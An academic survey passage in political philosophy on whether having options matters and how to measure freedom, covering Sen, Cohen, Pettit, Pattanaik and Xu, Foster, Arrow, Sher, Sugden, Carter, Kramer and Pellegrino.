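Both Sen and Hurka gave weight to what a person actively does. In 1993 the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen gave it too much. Food keeps a baby alive and healthy, and these benefits are more than pleasure, but the baby does not choose them. Adults also benefit passively from living in a place free of malaria or being fed through a drip. Cohen introduced the word "midfare" for everything that goods do for people between their having the goods and their feeling satisfied, whether or not they take an active part.

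Cohen thought Sen had used "capability" in two senses, sometimes to cover all of midfare and sometimes to imply the freedom to achieve things for oneself. He argued that switching between these senses led Sen to an "athletic" picture of well-being that "overestimates the place of freedom and activity". Sen answered that he had never intended this picture, and that other people's choices could greatly expand what a person is able to do.

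The charge barely weakens the argument of the 1987 lecture. Sen says there that choosing may be an important functioning, and many others could still require no choice. A baby can benefit from nourishment she has not chosen. But Cohen's malaria example again shows that not every option matters. When a government eradicates the disease, nobody can choose to live with the risk of catching it, but it would be odd to regret losing that option.

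Pettit defended Sen differently, by arguing that freedom depends on a person's preference being decisive and does not require active choice. Her preference is decisive when she gets what she prefers because she prefers it. Sen's own example is an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would have refused it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. She chooses nothing at the time, but her preference still determines what happens to her. Similarly, the police may protect someone's freedom by preventing street crime, as long as they do so because citizens want it and would have to change their behaviour if citizens did not.

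For Pettit, a person's preference is decisive only if she would have got what she preferred whatever it was. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The nurse's preference fails this test once the ministry has withdrawn the other courses. She gets the training she prefers, but she would not have got engineering if she had preferred that. This is a good reason to say that she is less free, but it does not show that her life is worse, which Sen treated as a separate question. Pettit concedes that Sen's critics could regard the freedom to eat badly or neglect one's health as a luxury if granting it leaves some people worse off.

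Pettit puts more weight on a second requirement, that a person's preference should not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to give his poor subjects plentiful food, excellent teachers and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. They may decline any of it, and the ruler is very likely to remain generous. Pettit argues that they still lack freedom, because everything they have depends on the ruler's goodwill. In a second version, they can secure their benefits by flattering the ruler and his family. Pettit finds this repellent, and suggests that in normal circumstances people should perhaps never give up capability for better prospects of living well.

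Someone who cares only about outcomes can object to the flattery, because people have to humiliate themselves, and to any chance that the ruler will change his mind. If we remove both, the subjects are still subordinate to a man who could take everything away. Many people would find that objectionable in itself, but the objection has little to do with the number of options, since the subjects could have the same options as the citizens of a democracy. The nurse was likewise subject to the ministry's power while all four courses were still open, if the ministry could have closed them as it pleased.

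Pettit connects the two requirements. He argues that a government could not secure people's independence by guaranteeing them good lives without letting them opt out. An authority able to stop people from opting out could presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would again depend on its favour. This argument supports having alternatives as a protection against power, so it does not apply when nobody is responsible for the loss, as when a leak ruins the food in a larder. It also treats alternatives as instrumentally valuable, since they matter because of the independence they secure.

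Pettit's defence therefore departs somewhat from the claim that choosing is valuable. It also attributes to Sen a concern with dependence that Sen did not always share. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, cites Sen's example of a disabled woman who can go out whenever she wants because volunteers always help her. Sen treats her as having the same capability as someone whose servants have to obey her. On Pettit's account she is less free, because the volunteers could stop helping.

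Begon agrees with Pettit that freedom requires control and that a decisive preference is enough for it, but she answers Cohen by separating well-being from public policy. She argues that people can benefit from things they did not bring about, so control need not be part of well-being. She thinks governments should still give people control over their lives, because doing so respects them as capable of setting their own goals. Wall makes a similar distinction in *Autonomy and Options*. He sets aside the duty to respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment and asks what autonomy contributes to her interests.

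Begon bases the case for capability on what governments owe their citizens, rather than on Sen's claim that a person is worse off when her unused options disappear. She does not try to persuade readers who would rather have governments maximise well-being, so her argument will mainly appeal to people who already think the state should avoid paternalism.

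## Attempts to rank option sets by the freedom they give, 1990 to 2016

Sen thought that the extent of choice matters as well as its existence, so we need some way to tell which of two option sets offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets by the freedom they give:

- **No choice.** All sets with only one option give the same freedom.
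- **Some choice.** Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets preserves their ranking, and so does removing an option that both contain.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options.

The nurse's four courses show why. By the first axiom, nursing alone gives as much freedom as a career at sea alone. If we add engineering to both, independence implies that {nursing, engineering} and {sea, engineering} give equal freedom. By the first axiom, engineering alone gives as much freedom as teaching alone, so adding the career at sea to both shows that {sea, engineering} and {sea, teaching} give equal freedom. So {nursing, engineering} and {sea, teaching} give equal freedom. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time in this way, so all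 sets of the same size give equal freedom.

The second axiom, which covers sets of different sizes, ranks {nursing, engineering} above {nursing}. When teaching is added to both, {nursing, engineering, teaching} ranks above {nursing, teaching}. Since all sets of three rank equally and all pairs rank equally, any set of three ranks above any pair. The same argument works for larger sets.

On this measure, the ministry reduced the woman's freedom from four to one. But as Garnett notes, Pattanaik and Xu criticised counting as naive. The theorem is useful because anyone who rejects counting has to give up at least one of the axioms.

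### Duplicates and terrible options

Pattanaik and Xu compared a traveller who can take a blue car or a train with one who can take a blue car or a red car. The first seems to have more freedom of choice, but counting options ranks them equally. The problem is the independence axiom, under which adding the same option to two sets does not change their ranking. A train alone and a red car alone may well give equal freedom, since neither traveller has any choice. But adding a blue car increases freedom much more for the traveller with the train than for the one with the red car, because the two cars are nearly the same option.

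Near-duplicates also cast doubt on the second axiom. Garnett imagines one fridge with fifty identical cans of Coke and another with five hundred. The second offers ten times as many options if each can is counted, but hardly anyone would care which fridge they could choose from. If a second can adds no freedom to the first, two options do not always give more freedom than one.

Sen objects that counting options ignores their quality. If one person can choose among three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another among three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal", counting the options ranks the two people as equally free. His example challenges the first axiom, which treats a great option on its own as giving no more freedom than a dismal one. Anyone who thinks a worthless option adds nothing to a great one will also reject the second axiom.

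A defender of counting can reply that the first person has better options without having more freedom. Garnett compares this to owning apples. Someone with better apples does not therefore have more of them, even if she is better off overall. Sen, by contrast, found it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences". Some of this disagreement may come from the word "freedom". Carter argues that the three axioms do not distinguish between freedom, choice and freedom of choice. Two people with one option each equally lack choice, but it is less obvious that they are equally free if one is confined to a cell and the other to a large island.

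Foster weakened the axioms to see how much each contributes. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, the two possible rankings are counting the options and treating all sets as equal. If we also allow an added option to turn one set's lead into a tie, but never to reverse it, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of two, the ministry could withdraw two of the four courses without reducing the woman's freedom, but withdrawing a third would reduce it. This ranking resembles the Sufficiency View that Schmidt rejects.

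Neither change meets the objections. Even a capped count treats the red car like the train and the dismal options like the great ones, because it keeps the first axiom. Foster concludes that this axiom is the main source of the result. He thinks counting would be hard to avoid if we knew only that the options were different, but we usually know a good deal about what people prefer. Foster instead ranked single options by the person's preference, and required that if one set is at least as good as each of two others, combining those two can't produce a better set. This gave him the best-element rule.

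Some economists tried to rank sets by both the number and the quality of their options. In 1993 Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu considered ranking sets by their best option and using the number of options only to break ties. This puts four courses above nursing alone, but never ranks a large set of poor options above a single good one. Sen suggested that one set gives at least as much freedom as another if we can pair each option in the second with a different option in the first that is at least as good. By this test, his three great options give more freedom than the three bad ones, but a single great option and a pair of bad ones are not comparable. Foster finds that when there are five options in strict order of preference, Sen's method leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided.

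These rankings match some common intuitions, but they don't explain why options a person will never choose should matter. Foster thinks the rankings are ad hoc without such an explanation.

### Counting as a kind of insurance

Counting seems to suit someone who values options as an end, since it ignores what she wants. Yet it is also a special case of Kreps's formula, which finds the best option in a set for each taste a person might come to have, and adds up the values. Suppose there is one possible taste for each option, and a person with that taste wants only that option:

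U(x, t) = 1 if t is the taste for x, and 0 otherwise

For each taste, the set contributes 1 if it contains the option that taste favours and 0 if it does not. Adding up these contributions gives:

V(S) = the number of options in S

For example, {nursing, engineering} gets 1 for the taste for nursing, 1 for the taste for engineering and nothing for the other two tastes, so it is worth 2. We can read each 1 as a one-in-four chance of satisfying a desire worth 4. A school-leaver who thinks she is equally likely to want each of the four courses, and would get nothing from a course she didn't want, will rank sets by size even if she cares only about outcomes.

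A woman who is certain she will want nursing, but values every available course equally as an end, ranks sets that contain nursing in the same way. As with Kreps's theorem, we cannot tell from a preference for larger sets alone whether someone wants more options because she is unsure what she will want or because she values having options for its own sake. To tell the two women apart, we would need other evidence about how sure each is of what she will want.

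The assumption that everything but one option is worthless is extreme, but counting does not depend on it. Foster describes a case in which a person thinks every ordering of the options equally likely, and an option is worth the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. Leaving out orderings with ties, her favourite of four courses is then worth 4 and her least favourite 1. On average, the best course in a set is worth:

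| Courses available | Average value of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 |

Larger sets are still better, so counting the courses gives the same ranking, but each additional course adds less than the one before. Even this pattern would not reveal her motive, because someone who values options for their own sake might also think the second option matters more than the fourth.

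### Judging sets by several preferences

In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster bases the explanation he found missing in the mixed rankings on a person's uncertainty about what she will want. He compares two sets under each preference she might turn out to have. One set gives at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under every one of those preferences, it contains something at least as good as anything in the other.

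His example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who sometimes wants to watch dancing and sometimes fights. Film W has far more dancing than fighting, film Z has more fighting than dancing, and film Y has equal amounts of each:

| Film | Value when she wants dancing | Value when she wants fights |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −3 | 3 |

The set {W, Z} gives Kamala more effective freedom than Y alone because it contains a film she prefers to Y whichever mood she is in, even though neither W nor Z is better than Y in both moods. Adding Y to {W, Z} makes no difference if she learns her mood before choosing a film. If she had to choose first, Y might be worth having as a safe choice, like path D in the earlier example.

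Kenneth Arrow reached a similar position in 1995, writing that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". Foster's ranking leaves some sets incomparable, but Arrow wanted a measure that could compare any two, so he gave each preference a probability and calculated the expected value of the best option. If Kamala's moods are equally likely, {W, Z} is worth half of 5 plus half of 3, or 4, while each film alone is worth 0. This is the same calculation as for paths A and B, so Arrow's measure treats freedom as a kind of option value.

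Judging sets by several preferences answers Sen's objection, since every preference he considers ranks his great options above his bad ones. It also helps with the car example. If the traveller might want a train but would never care about a car's colour, adding a train to the blue car raises the set's ranking, while adding a red car does not. If there is a slight chance that she would mildly prefer red, Arrow's measure gives the red car a small value.

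The result depends on which preferences we include. If we include only one, as when we know exactly what the person wants, Foster's method reduces to the best-element rule. If we include every logically possible preference, as when we know nothing about what the person wants, one set is sure to give more freedom than another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more. Foster extends the method to compare the remaining sets by counting all the options that each set matches or beats under every preference, whether or not they are in the set. When every possible preference is included, a set matches or beats only the options it contains, so the extended method ranks sets by how many options they contain.

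The nurse's case falls near the second extreme, since she would never have wanted the other courses. If we consider only the preferences she might actually have, the ministry has taken nothing from her. To conclude on this approach that it has taken something, we would have to include preferences that a reasonable person in her position might have, as Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998. We would then need to explain why her freedom should depend on preferences she will never have. One explanation is that a government should not rely on its own beliefs about what each citizen wants. That is a good reason for officials to use the broader measure, but it doesn't show that the nurse is worse off.

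### Measuring variety

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe offered another way to deal with near-duplicates in 2002. They valued a set by the attributes of its options, such as being fast or cheap. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, applies their theory to freedom. If λ(A) is the value of being able to bring about attribute A, then:

V(S) = Σ λ(A), over every attribute A that at least one option in S has

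We count each attribute once, however many options have it. Suppose being able to go by car is worth 4, being able to go by train is worth 4, and each particular vehicle is worth another 1. A red car alone and a train alone are both worth 5. Adding a blue car raises the train set to 10 but the red car set only to 6, because that set already lets the traveller go by car. Pattanaik and Xu's first two axioms hold in this example and only independence fails. If we instead give each particular option a value of 1 and ignore every other attribute, the value of a set is again the number of options in it.

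It also matters whether one option combines several attributes. In an example based on Sher's, a citizen can either go for a walk unpunished or protest and go to prison. She can oppose the government or avoid punishment, but not both. Sher therefore adds a separate value for being able to protest without punishment. A highwayman's victim who can keep either his money or his life is in a similar position.

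This measure captures more than counting does about why some options matter, but it does not settle whether they matter as ends. Nehring and Puppe's formula has the same mathematical form as Kreps's. We can treat being able to go by car as an attribute worth 4, or suppose that the traveller might develop tastes that make any car worth 4 and a train worth nothing, and the numbers are the same. Sher proves that the equivalence still holds when people rank sets of lotteries, which gives the richer rankings that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini used. So we cannot tell even from those rankings whether the traveller wants variety for its own sake or as insurance.

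Sher points out that the two interpretations require different information. To assess the value of flexibility, we need to know what people might come to want. If access to an attribute is valued as an end, we have to judge how important it is that people can bring the attribute about, whether or not they ever do.

### Sher's combined measure

Sher thinks that freedom matters in both ways, so he adds the two values together:

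V(S) = α × instrumental value + (1 − α) × intrinsic value

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. He derives this formula from two conditions. The first is that the overall value of a set depends only on the two components, and rises when either one rises and the other does not fall. The second is that facing one of two sets at random is worth the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. The proof adapts a theorem that John Harsanyi used in 1955 to argue for adding up the welfare of different people.

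Suppose the nurse's best course is worth 10 to her, and we measure the intrinsic value of her options by counting them. With α at 0.9, the four courses together are worth 9 + 0.4 = 9.4 and nursing alone is worth 9 + 0.1 = 9.1, so she loses 0.3 when the ministry leaves her only nursing. With α at 0.5, she loses 1.5. The theorem does not determine which weight is right or whether counting is the right measure of intrinsic value, and Sher regards both as value judgements. Someone who thinks options have no intrinsic value will reject the first condition, so for them the question of weights does not arise.

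The formula can also assign value to a particular unused option. In one of Sher's examples, a worker can take a well-paid job with a one-in-ten risk of death or a badly paid job with no risk, and she prefers the dangerous one. If the safe job disappears, she still takes the dangerous job, so the instrumental value of her options is unchanged. But if being able to choose certain survival has intrinsic value, she loses that value. Sher uses the example to show how the calculation works and does not insist that survival has this kind of value.

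Sher argues that some freedoms have intrinsic value by imagining a law that forbids only the government's supporters from criticising it. They would never have done so, and the law leaves the government's opponents free to speak. The law still seems a serious violation of freedom. A critic might reply that everyone benefits from free speech and that this law would set a dangerous precedent. Sher answers that the law would still seem wrong even if it were likely to provoke a backlash that made such laws rarer. He suspects that people who respond to each such case with a new story about bad consequences have already decided that the freedom matters.

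Partha Dasgupta, whom Sher quotes, warns that "What appears 'intrinsic' may have a deep instrumental root." People who have lived under governments that abuse their power may object to the law out of a well-founded habit, even when told to assume that no abuse will follow. The law also discriminates between citizens according to their opinions, which could explain why it wrongs the government's supporters without making their lives worse. The example therefore fits respect-based value at least as well as the claim that an unused option is good for the person who has it.

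### Can a measure of freedom be neutral?

Both Arrow's and Sher's measures depend on judgements about what people might want or what is important for them to be able to do. Counting options might look fairer, since it requires no judgement about which are better. Garnett explains why liberals want some neutrality about this. Governments can be wrong about what is good, and people make discoveries by trying ways of life that others disapprove of. Many liberals also think it matters that people can live by their own values, and that a state should not coerce them for reasons they can reasonably reject.

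These reasons seem to favour variety over number. A state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers couples dozens of certificate designs does little to accommodate different ways of life. But judgements of variety depend on what people find important. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that someone who can be a baseball pitcher or a poet has more freedom than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. We agree because we classify jobs by the kind of work they involve. If we classified them by first letter, the pitcher and the poet would be the similar pair.

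In 2003 Robert Sugden argued that the same problem affects every measure of opportunity. To measure a set we have to divide it into options, and unless the division is arbitrary, it will reflect what people normally want to choose. He concluded that "measures of opportunity are biased against individuality and originality". Suppose a school-leaver, unusually, wants to work as a nurse on a ship. The ministry offers nursing and careers at sea but forbids combining them. If we count only the standard courses, she still has all four options, although she cannot do the one thing she wants.

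Carter tries to avoid ordinary categories by measuring the physical changes people can bring about. The ban on combining the courses does reduce freedom on his measure, since the ban prevents some physical movements. Sugden asks why physics should have priority over the perspective of a biologist or an artist. Being free to use blue instead of green may matter a great deal to a painter, although the physical movements are almost the same.

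Carter replied by distinguishing three properties a measure of freedom might have. A measure is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral if it does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others, so it can be more or less neutral depending on how many positions the set includes. It is value-independent if we can justify using it without appealing to ethical considerations. In Carter's view, Sugden shows at most that no measure is value-independent. Carter needs only a value-free measure, and he accepts that we may have ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure.

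Garnett thinks this reply may miss Sugden's point. He reads Sugden as accepting that we need ethical reasons to value opportunity. Sugden then claims, on this reading, that if we value it because people may discover new ways to live, we need a measure that is neutral between all the values they could discover, and no measure can be. But Garnett agrees with Carter that this does not make measurement impossible. We can learn something about what kind of room for individuality people need from our reasons for wanting them to have it, so we can argue about which measure captures it best.

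Garnett would combine the value of particular options, their variety and their number. He keeps variety even though it isn't fully neutral, because people who disagree about what is good often agree about what is similar. For example, two people who disagree about abortion may agree that a choice between contraception and abortion offers more variety than a choice between two packets of the same contraceptive. He also counts the options, because relying on variety alone would commit us entirely to one way of classifying them. He thinks the weight of each part should depend on how strong the reasons for neutrality are.

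This is a reasonable compromise, but a bare count gives little protection to people with unusual values. Someone has to decide what to count, and the count doesn't help the school-leaver who wants to nurse at sea unless whoever draws up the list has thought of that career. Carter's physical measure works better for her, because it doesn't need a list of careers, but worse for the painter.

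## Carter and Kramer on freedom as valuable whatever the options, 1995 to 2023

Measuring overall freedom has little point unless overall freedom matters. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not to be confused with Gerald Dworkin) and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka thought it does not. As Cote describes their view, people have reason to care about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech, conscience and assembly, but not about how much freedom anyone has in total. These freedoms matter because they help people live good lives, or because a state that protects them shows equal concern and respect for its citizens.

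If this is right, talk of "more freedom" is redundant. For example, if being free to worship is worth 8 to a citizen, being free to publish is worth 6, and being free to park on the pavement is worth nothing, the three freedoms together are worth 14 to her. A measure of her overall freedom that also comes to 14 adds no information. A different result, such as 3 for the number of freedoms, would add some, but Dworkin and Kymlicka saw no reason to care about it.

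Carter replied in *The Independent Value of Freedom* (*Ethics*, 1995) and at greater length in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He agrees that a measure built from the values of particular options makes talk of overall freedom redundant, but says that Dworkin and Kymlicka considered only that kind of measure. He defines freedom as having non-specific value if the value of a set of freedoms depends partly on how much freedom the set contains. The citizen's three freedoms would then be worth 14 plus an amount for how much freedom they give her. The freedom to park on the pavement would add to that extra amount, even though it has no specific value to her.

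Carter also argues that liberals need a measure of this kind because they use freedom to justify other things. A liberal who defends private property because it gives people more freedom than common ownership cannot also define freedom as not having one's property rights violated, since the defence would be circular. Carter thinks both Ronald Dworkin and the libertarian Robert Nozick build their views of justice into the meaning of freedom, so neither can appeal to freedom to show what is wrong with the other's view. This is a good reason to describe freedom without assuming a theory of justice. But it does not show that the total amount of freedom matters, because a liberal could defend private property by pointing to its effect on particular freedoms.

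### Carter's reasons for wanting more freedom of any kind

Part of Carter's case rests on how people feel. A prisoner is overjoyed at her sudden release, and according to Cote, Carter thinks we can explain this without supposing that she has any particular use for her freedom in mind. This is weak evidence, because most prisoners badly want many particular things, such as seeing their families or going for a walk, and someone can be happy about all of them without listing any. At most, the example shows that people value freedom in general, without giving a reason why they should.

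Carter's argument from ignorance is the familiar point that people who cannot be sure what they will want have reason to keep many options open. The value of having many options is then instrumental and depends on people's ignorance. Schmidt later extends this argument to future generations. Carter also points out that people's aims change, but this adds nothing unless the changes are hard to predict. If a woman finishing school knew that she would nurse until she was forty and then teach, she would need only the nursing and teaching courses.

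Even for people who do not know what they will want, the argument supports less than Carter needs. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 60% chance of wanting nursing, 30% engineering, 9% teaching and 1% a career at sea. Every course is of some use to her, but if each is equally good for someone who wants it, nursing alone is worth more than the other three together. The amount of freedom she has is a reliable guide to its usefulness only if she thinks she is about equally likely to want each option, and treating the number of options as a form of insurance relied on that same assumption.

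Carter's comparison with money obscures this. A pound can be spent on whatever its owner turns out to want, so someone with no idea what she will buy should still prefer two pounds to one, but a place on an engineering course is useful only to someone who wants to be an engineer. An option set is therefore more like a collection of vouchers, each valid for one thing, than a sum of money. Adding vouchers to a collection is better than removing them, but ten vouchers can easily be less useful than three others. So the comparison with money doesn't show that the value of freedom rises with its amount.

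Freedom may also be a means to social progress. Carter draws on John Stuart Mill's arguments that free speech is the best way to find and spread the truth, and that protecting individual liberty promotes the general welfare. This value is again instrumental, but much of it goes to people other than the person who has the freedom. The argument partly holds even if we know exactly what people will want. We may know that people will want a cure for a disease without knowing which line of research will produce it, so we have reason to let researchers try several. But the benefit comes from someone using the freedom, so an option that nobody would ever take produces no discoveries. An option that one person ignores may still be the one that somebody else needs.

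Another argument is based on liberal neutrality. Kymlicka holds that only the freedom to do meaningful things has value. According to Cote, Carter replies that we often cannot tell which options are meaningful to whom, and that a neutral state should not try to rule on the question, so it has to treat freedom as valuable whatever the options are. This argument concerns how governments should treat freedom and does not establish that freedom is valuable as an end. It might also fail for a government that knew what every citizen would want, since that government could give each of them those options without judging whose wants were better.

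Carter's argument from autonomy holds even for a person who knew all her future wants, because she could still stick to a principle at some cost to herself. He follows Lawrence Crocker, who described an "autonomy complex" of valuable behaviour that includes taking risks, holding to a principle, making sacrifices and admitting mistakes. As Cote explains, people can behave in these ways whatever their aims, so Carter concludes that they need freedom in general and not just the freedom to do certain things. Freedom's value here is constitutive, because freedom is part of autonomy.

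But even if any of many different options could give a person room to be autonomous, it doesn't follow that each further option makes her more so. A choir needs altos, and it may not matter which ones it gets, but the fiftieth may add nothing. Joseph Raz, whom Cote cites as holding a view similar to Carter's, says only that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. If nursing and engineering are enough for that, the ministry can withdraw teaching and the career at sea without making the woman less autonomous.

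Carter can argue that every extra option is valuable as an end by using Hurka's claim that a person has more effect on the world when she rejects more alternatives. This is the only one of Carter's arguments on which freedom has intrinsic value. It does not depend on ignorance, but it works best for options that the person has considered. Boccacci notes that Carter reports several objections to Hurka's example of the two option sets but does not find them decisive.

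### How Carter measures extent

If the amount of freedom matters, there has to be a way of saying how much someone has. Carter starts from a formula by Hillel Steiner:

freedom = F / (F + U)

F is the number of actions a person can perform without anyone preventing her, and U is the number that other people prevent her from performing. If she can do 60 things and other people stop her from doing 20 more, her freedom is 60/80, or 0.75.

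Actions are hard to count. A driver who puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn has moved her arm, extended it out of the window and signalled. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory, these are three acts, and because we could keep adding descriptions of what she did, F and U might both be infinite. Carter therefore adopts Donald Davidson's theory, on which the driver performed one act, a bodily movement, that we have described in three ways.

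Counting only bodily movements leaves out their effects. In Cote's example, two people can both clap their hands, but only one can start an avalanche by doing so. Carter wants to say that that person has more freedom in this respect, so he weights each movement by how much space and time its foreseeable results take up. He also avoids counting the same result twice. Someone who can fire a gun with either hand has two movements available, but if the bullet would follow the same path either way, its flight counts only once.

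According to Boccacci, Carter and Kramer also both count combinations of actions, such as keeping both one's money and one's life, in their accounts of overall freedom. Both weight future freedoms by the probability that nobody will interfere with them.

Sugden and Garnett examined whether such a measure can be neutral between people's values. A more immediate worry is that an action's physical size is a poor guide to its importance. Whispering a prayer takes up hardly any space compared with starting an avalanche, so on Carter's measure the freedom to pray makes little difference to how free a person is.

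### Kramer's weights

Charles Taylor had raised this problem in an essay defending a richer idea of freedom. He argued that the freedom to express one's religious beliefs should count for more than the freedom to cross the road regardless of traffic lights. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer accepted much of this concern. His measure starts with the physical extent of the actions available to a person, as Carter's does, but then applies "evaluative multipliers" that give more weight to important freedoms.

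Steiner's fraction can show what such weights do. Imagine two countries in which people could perform 1,000 units of action if nobody interfered, of which 10 are acts of worship. One country bans worship and has no traffic rules. The other allows worship, but its traffic rules remove 50 units of movement. Counting a unit of worship as 20 ordinary units reverses the ranking:

| | Worship banned, no traffic rules | Worship allowed, many traffic rules |
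|---|---|---|
| Available units | 990 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Freedom without weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Freedom if worship counts 20 times | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Most people would call the second country freer, so the weights bring the measure closer to ordinary judgement. Carter objects that the weights also reintroduce specific value. Worship is multiplied by 20 because being free to worship in particular is valuable, so the result mixes how much freedom people have with how good their freedoms are. The same total of 200 could come from 10 units of worship or from 200 units of something trivial.

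In a related argument from 1995, Carter says most writers are inconsistent because they hold that an action's value does not affect whether a person is free to perform it, but allow value to affect how free she is overall. These views can be consistent, since a coin's value does not affect whether it is in someone's purse but does affect how much money the purse contains. Carter's better reply is that adding up the coins' values measures the amount of money, while he wants to measure the equivalent of the number of coins.

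Kramer answers by distinguishing the value of doing something from the value of being free to do it. He argues that the value of freedom as such does not depend on how good the actions are, but can depend on how valuable it is to be free to perform them. He therefore gives a freedom extra weight only for its contribution to values that freedom in general serves or forms part of, such as autonomy. Under this rule, the freedom to worship could count for more because choosing one's religion is a large part of living autonomously, but not because worship pleases God.

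This is a real restriction, but it does not remove the problem Carter identified. If the freedom to worship gets a weight of 20 and the freedom to park on the pavement a weight of 1, the difference still comes from what each is a freedom to do. Carter said in 2021 that he had never understood why Kramer's restriction was supposed to help. By then he and Steiner had set out further objections in a paper for a collection in Kramer's honour, and Kramer had written replies to papers in the collection.

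Carter and Kramer disagree partly because "valuable whatever the options" can mean either that every freedom counts for something or that equally extensive freedoms count equally. Kramer's measure is compatible with the first, weaker claim, since it gives even a trivial freedom a positive weight. Carter needs the stronger claim, because otherwise the value of freedom as such does not depend only on its amount. But his arguments from ignorance and autonomy for freedom's non-specific value support the weaker claim better, because people are more likely to want some options than others, and some options matter more to living autonomously. These arguments therefore fit Kramer's weighted measure more closely than Carter's own.

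Carter may still be right to keep extent separate from value. He accepts that measures based on the value of options are useful, and objects only to calling them measures of freedom. A government could publish one figure for the extent of people's freedom and another for the value of their options. But if it had to choose between a policy that improved the first figure and one that improved the second, it would have to decide how much each should count, which is much the same decision Kramer faces in setting his weights.

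### Pellegrino's objection

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, agrees with Carter and Kramer that freedom matters and that it might be measurable, but denies that it has any value of its own. He begins with a case that seems to favour them. In the 1970s, Vasilij lives contentedly in Moscow as a committed Communist and has no other option. Rose, an equally contented Communist, lives in New York and has many others. Rose's life seems better than Vasilij's, although both are living as they want to. The case resembles the nurse's, except that Vasilij also lives under a dictatorship, and readers may be objecting to that.

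Pellegrino then describes three other lives. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano at five, and he became a fine pianist without ever considering anything else. Franz, the son of poor peasants, discovered the violin late, chose it and succeeded. Wolfgang freely moved from one bizarre project to another, failed at all of them and lives on welfare. According to Pellegrino, anyone who gives freedom value of its own must rank Wolfgang equal to Franz and above Ludwig. He finds this implausible and ranks Franz first, Ludwig second and Wolfgang last.

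The conclusion follows only if nothing but freedom counts. Carter says the value of freedom as such and its value in terms of other things both matter, so he can put Ludwig above Wolfgang because of Ludwig's music. For the same reason, Kymlicka's observation that people seek out commitments and relationships that reduce their freedom is no objection to Carter.

A more serious objection is what Pellegrino calls the "liberal repugnant conclusion". He argues that if freedom has value of its own, then for any set that contains a valuable option, some larger set of worthless options is better. Suppose a valuable option is worth 10 and every option adds 0.1 for freedom. A set with only the valuable option is worth 10.1, and a set of 102 worthless options is worth 10.2. The second set counts as better, but no one should want to trade an excellent career for a choice of 102 pointless ones.

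Carter can avoid this if each additional option adds less value than the one before and the total never exceeds some limit. If freedom alone can never be worth more than 5, no number of worthless options is as good as one option worth 10, even though more freedom is always better than less. But additional options would then soon add very little, so people who already have many would have only a slight reason to want more.

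Pellegrino's example also bears only on the claim that freedom is valuable as an end. He stipulates that the options are worthless, but Carter's argument from ignorance assumes that people lack this kind of knowledge. In real life, some of the 102 careers might turn out to be worth having.

Pellegrino proposes that freedom enables or intensifies the value of other things. He compares it to the conditions that make a teasing joke good. The joke is funny among friends when its target is there to hear it, and may be cruel otherwise. The target's presence has no value by itself, but it allows the joke to add to the friendship. In the same way, he argues, freedom makes a valuable life more valuable without being a further good to add to the total.

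Pellegrino describes this in two ways, with different consequences for the nurse. Sometimes freedom works like a switch, so that an otherwise valuable option has value only if the person chose it freely. In one of his rankings, a set containing a single valuable option is no better than a set of worthless ones. Elsewhere freedom works like an amplifier, increasing the value an option already has, and he ranks the single valuable option higher. The amplifier is more plausible, since Ludwig's music seems worth something although he never chose it. But then the nurse loses something when the ministry withdraws the other courses, because nursing would have been worth more if she had chosen it from four. So Pellegrino can agree with Carter that she has lost something and disagree only about whether it is a separate good.

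The two views do give different results when people choose trivial or harmful things. To compare them, let a choice from ten options add 4.5 on Carter's view, or multiply the value of what the person chooses by 1.45 on Pellegrino's:

| What the person does | With no alternative | From ten options, freedom adds 4.5 | From ten options, freedom multiplies by 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something good, worth 10 | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
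| Something pointless, worth 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Something bad, worth −10 | −10 | −5.5 | −14.5 |

The nurse's case is in the top row, where the two calculations agree, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Pellegrino relies on the other rows. He says that freedom is pointless when people use it for trifles, and that wrongdoing is worse when it is free than when it is forced.

The claim about wrongdoing is persuasive, but it seems to concern blame. We blame a thief more if nobody forced him to steal, but it does not follow that he is worse off for having had a choice. If officials had assigned another man the same series of hopeless projects that Wolfgang chose for himself, Wolfgang would be more responsible for wasting his life, and he might look more foolish. But many people would rather waste their own lives than have officials waste them. This suggests that the bottom row of Pellegrino's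 column measures how badly the person behaved rather than how well his life went.

### Options that nobody should take

Nothing bad comes of a bad option that a person never takes. Carter distinguishes having a choice from making one. According to Pellegrino, Carter thinks it can be good to have the choice of a worthless action even if doing it would be bad. Kramer's distinction between doing something and being free to do it leads to the same view.

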